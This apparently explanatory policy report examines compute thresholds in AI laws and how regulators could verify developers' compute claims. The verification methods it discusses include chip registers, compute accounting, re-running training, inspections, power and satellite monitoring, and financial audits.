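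Compute thresholds also exempt most companies. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, although thousands develop or adapt AI models. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as a first filter that leads to notification and further tests, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. The laws mostly follow this advice. Under the EU Act, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

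Hooker (2024) was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. The objection is strongest when a developer can get the same capability with much less training compute.

### Efficiency and distillation

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better training methods halved the compute required for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. The paper's uncertainty range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a three-year figure between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25.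 The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the largest developers benefit from the same improvements. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argued that companies with the most compute will therefore tend to discover new capabilities first. A threshold near the frontier could then warn an authority before smaller developers catch up. This is a good argument for using compute to find new risks, but such a threshold would not catch smaller developers once a known dangerous capability takes much less compute to reproduce.

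Legislators can change the compute threshold, though lowering it to follow efficiency gains would cover many more companies. Hooker suggested thresholds that change along with current models. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027.

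Distillation can reduce the compute much faster. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which may gain much of the large model's ability without repeating its training. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates one trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model one-tenth the size. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on them takes about 6 × 10^22. Even if both count, as they should under the EU's method, the total is less than 3 percent of 10^25 FLOP.

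New York's legislature anticipated this. The original RAISE Act covered certain models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $5 million buys roughly 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s, so the clause would have covered models well below the main threshold. But the distilled model in the example would have cost about $500,000 at most, too little to be covered. The amended Act has no separate test for distilled models.

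A developer that distils its own frontier model will usually already have duties because of the larger model. The gap mainly concerns small companies that distil another developer's model. They would probably not be identified through a compute threshold or a record of large chip purchases, so the original developer may have to detect and stop the copying.

### Compute used after training

Some models give better answers when they spend longer working on a problem, but this computation happens during inference, so it does not count towards a training threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to generate a million tokens for one problem, which is one five-hundred-millionth of a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more useful or more dangerous by letting it work longer, without changing its legal status.

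The state laws cover part of this problem. The computing used for reinforcement learning counts towards a model's training total, including what the model uses to generate answers while it learns. The laws also require companies to submit quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. But a company has none of these duties if its model's training total never exceeds 10^26 operations, however many copies of the model it runs.

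A cluster threshold would be more useful here, because running many copies of a model for long periods takes many chips even without training. The American proposal would have covered a company with 100,000 H100s even if it only ran finished models. Current laws depend entirely on training and have no equivalent. However, most of the sites a cluster threshold covers may be serving ordinary customers.

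### Who does the counting

All these laws rely on the developer to notice that it has crossed the threshold. A developer near the threshold can lower its total by treating some of the work as separate experiments. If its cloud bill implies 3 × 10^26 FLOP and it claims that its largest model used only 0.9 × 10^26, the bill would not prove the claim wrong, because experiments could account for the difference.

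The American state laws do not require developers to publish a compute figure, so a developer's claim about how much compute it used in training is hard to examine. California's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety framework, so it would not clearly apply to a wrong operation count. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can check who is covered.

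The exact compute count matters much less for the largest runs. The chips in SpaceX's financing could perform at least 28 times 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a frontier run using most of them would cross the threshold under any reasonable counting method. Relying on self-reporting is a more serious problem when a developer is just above the threshold or is willing to hide a run completely. Detecting a hidden run requires evidence that the developer does not control.

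### Size and spending as triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating the largest developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. The rules could apply to developers whose total spending on AI research is above a threshold. This would avoid arguments about which experiments belong to which training run, and a large developer could not escape its duties by distilling a smaller model.

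The three states combine both approaches by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of a company's ability to train a model. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would avoid the duties of a large developer, including the ownership statements in New York and Illinois.

New York's original RAISE Act used a spending test. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A large developer was one that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The legislature replaced this definition of a large developer with a revenue test to match California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

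The original spending test would have covered a laboratory without revenue, and an authority could have checked the spending against financial records. But the spending needed for a given run depends on prices. Renting enough H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million to $210 million. If rents fell by a little over half, even a run at the top of that range would cost less than $100 million, and the test would not cover it.

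A test based on all compute spending would be easier to check than one limited to training, because no one would have to separate training costs from the rest. With a threshold of $100 million a year, it would cover many companies that only run finished models. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about two days, so an authority interested only in the largest developers could set the threshold many times higher and still cover them.

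## Proposals for checking reports against independent evidence

An authority needs evidence from outside the developer to find a false or missing report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sorts possible breaches by where they would be hidden. The table simplifies this division and adds hypothetical examples.

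| What could be wrong | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A declared job is not what the developer says it is | A training run appears in the log as a weather simulation | Re-running part of the job |
| Declared chips do undeclared work | A cluster spends one week in ten on an unreported training run | Compute accounting |
| Someone holds undeclared chips | A company leaves a building full of servers out of its report | Chip register and inspections |

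A company with something to hide will look for the weakest of these checks. If compute accounting would expose a breach nine times in ten but the chip register only five, the company will use unregistered chips and have an even chance of escaping detection. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

### Chip registers

A chip register is a record, kept for an authority, of who holds which AI chips and where. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed catching forbidden training runs by inspecting a random sample of each company's chips. His plan first needs a directory of chip owners, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about. If a company owned 50,000 chips and declared 30,000, inspectors could examine every declared chip, find nothing wrong and miss a training run on the other 20,000.

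The table shows how such a register could work.

| Event | Who reports it | What goes in the register | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | Serial number and model | The maker leaves out a batch |
| Sale or transfer | Seller and buyer | New owner, its beneficial owners and the site | A front company buys the chips |
| Rental or move | Owner | Main customer or new site | The entry is late or missing |
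| Disposal | Owner | Reason and proof of destruction | The owner reports working chips as scrap |

Both sides need to confirm a sale. Otherwise a company could keep its chips and register them to someone else.

Shavit would start counting chips at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with circuits small enough for efficient AI training, so an authority could compare the number of chips leaving them with the number in the register. If unfinished chips disappeared on the way to another factory, their last recorded holder would be responsible. An owner that reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed would face an investigation.

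Random inspections would also test the register. The inspector would name a serial number, and the owner would have to produce that chip. Shavit wants the number built into the chip and readable by software. A printed label would not be enough, since the alleged smugglers in the New York case put labels on non-working replicas.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the share that is missing:

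Chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips requested)

If a company has secretly sold 10 percent of its registered chips, an inspector who asks to see 22 of them at random has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that the company cannot produce. If it has sold 1 percent, the inspector has to ask for about 230 to have the same chance. These figures are nearly the same for a company with 10,000 chips and one with a million, which makes sampling practical for the largest owners.

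*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed methods and rates chip registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. A register would still rely on owners to report most changes between inspections. Location verification could confirm that a chip is near its registered address, but neither method shows what the chip computes.

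### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means matching the chip-hours a site had available against the workloads it declares. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The data centre logs what its chips do, a verifier checks the log, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

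Suppose that a site has 10,000 H100s and the verifier examines 30 days:

Available: 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

Declared jobs: 6.5 million chip-hours

Unexplained: 0.7 million chip-hours

At 40 percent utilisation, the unexplained hours could have supported this much training:

0.7 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The unexplained hours come to 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, so this site could not have hidden a reportable training run in one month. Ten such months would add up to 10^25 FLOP, however, so the verifier has to total the unexplained hours across months and across all the sites that a developer uses.

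The gap may have a legitimate explanation, because chips break down, sit idle between jobs, or run small experiments that the developer does not have to report.

The declared 6.5 million chip-hours may also be too high, because a developer could declare real jobs and exaggerate how long they took. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe starts from the number of operations in the declared jobs and works out how long they should have taken:

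Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Declared jobs totalling 9.36 × 10^24 FLOP would take 6.5 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. The next table shows how the result changes if the verifier thinks the chips could have run faster.

| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Possible hidden training |
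|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 45 percent | 5.8 million | 1.4 million | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50 percent | 5.2 million | 2.0 million | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

A verifier that assumed 50 percent utilisation would suspect an honest developer whose chips run at 40 percent, while one that assumed 40 percent would overlook 1.3 million chip-hours at a dishonest developer that achieved 50 percent. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high but achievable utilisation and offering slower developers technical help to reach it. The verifier would have to revise the figure often, since better software can raise utilisation considerably within a year.

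The same percentage error can hide more computing at a larger site. With 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the same unexplained share of about 10 percent is 21 million chip-hours, enough for 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP there, the verifier would have to account for all but about 3 percent of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips will have sizeable errors, and think such measurements suit situations where a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

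One proposal is to count the hours that chips are active by putting electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers, sealed so that tampering leaves a trace. If a busy H100 and its share of the server draw 1.25 kilowatts, and an idle one draws a third of that, then 0.7 million busy chip-hours use about 580 megawatt-hours more than the same number of idle ones. That is about 6 percent of the 9,000 megawatt-hours or so that the whole site would use in the month at full load, a difference an ordinary meter can register. Predicting how much power the declared jobs should have used is harder, because power use varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chips move and the temperature.

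### Re-running declared work

A developer could fill the gap in its accounts by reporting a job that never took place. To detect this, a verifier can rerun part of the reported job and check whether it gives the same result.

During training, the developer saves the model's internal values at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the training data. It gives the verifier a hash of these files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Later, the verifier picks a few intervals at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for each interval, using the saved values from its start and the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved values. The two should be very close but not identical, because large clusters do not repeat long calculations exactly.

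Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a training run has 1,000 intervals and a tenth of them are false, re-running 22 chosen at random gives a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, re-running 22 intervals would take about 150,000 H100 chip-hours, or $230,000 to $460,000 at the rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that every false interval fails the test. Shavit reports that researchers had already found ways to make false records pass an early version of the test. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, and that verifiers keep some of their tests secret. Committing in advance does not work well for reinforcement learning, because much of the training data does not exist yet. In 2026, Ansari still classed these methods as requiring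 research.

The trusted computer is also difficult to provide. It has to run the developer's most valuable files without leaking them, and the verifier must be sure that nobody has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart consider such infrastructure a lot to ask of rival governments. A regulator and a company in the same country might find it easier to agree on a site.

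Reports of non-AI work need their own checks. Anyone can quickly verify the results of cryptocurrency mining, but a climate simulation is harder to check. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a declared job makes sense for the organisation. For example, a major AI company that reported using $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would deserve a closer look. Workload classification could add evidence, but it would not identify the model.

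### Inspections

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments gave them access to data centres. They also think such access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues would borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear site with its building plans during construction. In a data centre, the same check could reveal a hidden room with space for another cluster.

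Shavit estimated the staff needed for a much more ambitious system, in which every chip regularly records a trace of the model it is training. The system was meant to have a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run above about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If the world's stock of chips were equivalent to 30 million H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

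The number of inspectors required grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply that this capacity was equivalent to 11 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would require about 85 to 130 inspectors. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require about a tenth as many. Strictly, Shavit's guarantee applies only to training runs of at least twice the threshold.

These estimates make inspection look practical, but chips would first need to be able to securely record traces of what they compute. Without those traces, an inspector can confirm that a chip is present and working but can learn little about what it computed the month before.

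### Power, permits and satellite images

Registers and inspections start from known owners and sites. To find an unknown cluster, an authority could look for the building and its electricity supply. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs 32,000 H100s, which draw about 40 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling.

A list of sites that use as much electricity as the 40-megawatt cluster would include many that do no AI training. Moody's, the credit-rating and data company, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or nearly 1,400 times as much as the cluster uses.

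Converting power into chips adds further error. Suppose a permit or grid agreement gives a site 100 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment add 10 to 50 percent to the 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the site could power 53,000 to 73,000 H100s. These could perform about 1.6 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But companies often reserve power long before they use it, as CoreWeave has done. If the site used only a quarter of its supply, the estimate would fall to between 4 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold.

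Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection but found no published study of how often it mistakes other work for AI training. Without known error rates, an unusual electricity bill could justify a question or an inspection but would hardly justify a penalty.

A planning application can give an address and an applicant months before any servers arrive, but the applicant may be a builder rather than the data center's eventual user. Hut 8, for example, at first did not name the user of its Texas campus.

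Satellite images can confirm that someone is building at the reported address. They show the size of the building, the cooling equipment outside and sometimes the electrical substation. Infrared images can also show heat. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Epoch AI's database of large data centres to argue that the biggest sites cannot stay hidden from satellites and power-grid monitoring. Detection is less certain for smaller or deliberately hidden sites.

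Moody's argues that a finished data centre may still lack the power or equipment to earn money, and that satellite monitoring may show lenders a delay before it appears in financial disclosures. Its evidence comes from Kayrros, a company that analyses satellite images, which found that a "meaningful share" of committed projects differed from their announced timelines. Moody's gives no figure for that share.

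Satellite images are most useful early in a project. Moody's divides a project into construction, connection to power, technical testing, installation and acceptance of tenants' computers, and stable operation. An image can show construction well and may show a power connection, but it shows almost nothing about testing or the computers inside. CoreWeave's lenders already receive monthly installation reports, so images would mainly help them check what the borrower tells them. Images matter less to a lender when the tenant has agreed to bear the cost of delays, as Moody's says many tenants have.

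### Comparing payments with registered chips

Someone also has to pay for a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their supplementary checks because an auditor can see whether an organisation's cash flows are consistent. Rahman compares such audits with the way anti-money-laundering authorities find customers who split payments to avoid a reporting limit. An authority could similarly audit organisations it suspects of buying compute without disclosing it.

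For example, CoreWeave's loan of May 2026 would, in full, help pay for about $4.3 billion of equipment, or about 62,000 GB300s at $70,000 each. If a register listed only 50,000 chips for the borrower, the other 12,000 could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is close to the American threshold. But if the chips had cost $86,000 each, the money would have bought only 50,000, and none would be missing.

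Dollar totals can therefore give reason for suspicion, but only more detailed records can confirm it or rule it out. For example, an authority could check the lenders' list of rack serial numbers against the register. The table lists similar comparisons.

| Records to compare | Suspicious result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's shipments and the register | Chips have left the factory but have no owner | They are in transit or in a warehouse |
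| Lender's rack list and the register | A financed rack has a different owner or site | The owner has replaced or moved it |
| Seller's invoices and the buyer's asset ledger | The buyer paid for more servers than it lists | It returned some, or another company in the group owns them |
| Cloud bills and declared training | The developer paid for far more chip-hours than it declared | It used them for experiments or to serve customers |

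Checking reports against independent evidence works best when the people keeping the records have opposing interests. A lender wants a complete list of its collateral, and a buyer does not want to pay for servers it never received. Falsifying every record would require several companies to cooperate.

Matching records would not have been enough in the New York case, where most of the paperwork may have been accurate. A register would have listed the South-East Asian intermediary as the owner. Asking where the intermediary's money came from might have revealed more, since payments from China were part of the evidence in the Texas case.

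### Who would need access

To make these comparisons, an AI authority would need access to loan files, sellers' invoices, export-licence applications, customs declarations and cloud bills. Different bodies hold these records under different confidentiality rules, and some customer contracts limit what a compute provider may disclose.

A legislature would have to decide which agencies may share which records, for what purpose they may share them, and how long the AI authority may keep them. New York could try this on a small scale, because one department there handles developers' statements and also supervises banks. However, many lenders to AI projects are outside the state's supervision. For a data centre in Indonesia with American chips and a loan from Singapore, at least three governments might have to cooperate.

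Financial audits can cover more purchases than loan records do, since a company that pays in cash still receives an invoice. They would be less useful for a company that designs its own chips, such as Google, because an auditor would need the invoices from the factory that makes the chips and the companies that assemble the servers. A government that controlled the factory, the bank and the data centre could keep all the records consistent with a false report. Rahman claims only that large purchases by private companies in market economies are easy to detect.

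### How far the methods have got

As of April 2026, according to Ansari, none of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. Parts of such a system exist, as the table shows. The last column gives Ansari's ratings, in which "deployable" means that working systems exist somewhere, even if no AI authority uses them.

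| Method | In use or tested | Only proposed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Makers' serial numbers and owners' ledgers are in use | An official register of all AI chips | Near-term |
| Compute accounting | Cloud bills and electricity meters are in use | An official balance of chip-hours with sealed meters | Billing data deployable; counting inside the chip requires research |
| Re-running | Researchers have tested early methods and found ways to fool them | A trusted cluster for checking the largest training runs | Requires research |
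| Inspection | Sellers and export officials visit some sites | Routine counts for an AI authority | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Operators meter their own sites | Use as evidence of a particular training run | Deployable for rough detection |
| Financial audit | Company audits and suspicious activity reports are in use | Matching payments with a chip register | Not rated |

### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

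Putting a meter on every AI chip would be expensive. If all the computing capacity at the end of 2025 had consisted of GB300s, this would have taken about 4.4 to 6.8 million meters. Using one meter per rack of 72 chips would have reduced the number to between 61,000 and 94,000. Baker and colleagues accept the larger errors that come with fewer meters. Shavit expects companies to tolerate verification that adds 1 percent to their computing costs much more readily than verification that adds 20 percent.

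Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the files needed to re-run a job include the model itself. Proponents reply that the trusted cluster would release only a short result, such as pass or fail. This would protect developers if the cluster were secure, but nobody has shown that one could withstand a government's hackers. Baker and colleagues consider a register of owners much less sensitive. They acknowledge that an enemy could use it to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

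A government could also misuse the information against companies or citizens it disliked. Shavit would exclude personal computers because he considers policing them unacceptable. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and want several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

Registration limits protect small users, but Rahman finds that training spread over many small sites could fall below them. He recommends registers, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections. Scher and Thiergart think that authorities may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Lowering the limits would bring in more universities and ordinary companies, so the promise to watch only the largest users may be hard to keep.

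False alarms would affect those smaller users most. If an authority checked 1,000 sites every month and wrongly flagged 2 percent of them, it would have to resolve 240 false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation, monitoring more closely, and finally imposing a temporary pause or partial penalty. A pause could be costly for a compute provider, whose loan depends on customers continuing to pay.

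Whistleblowers could prevent unnecessary investigations, because an employee may know whether a discrepancy is a mistake or a lie. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, which suggests how many people might know about a large hidden training run. A company could tell only a small, loyal group, but it would still need people to install and maintain the machines.

The chips already in use are the hardest problem for a new register. Shavit noted in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to find or modify, but expected these to matter less as newer chips became faster. The number has since grown to millions. If a register missed 2 percent of the capacity that existed at the end of 2025, the missing chips would equal 220,000 to 340,000 H100s, compared with the 32,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

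Those chips probably have many owners, most of whom have no reason to train a secret model. Baker and colleagues think an authority could trace many of them afterwards. Sellers' invoices and lenders' rack lists would be a good place to start, but the longer governments wait, the more often the chips will have changed owners. Hopper chips were still renting at high prices in late 2026, so owners may keep them in use for longer than Shavit expected.
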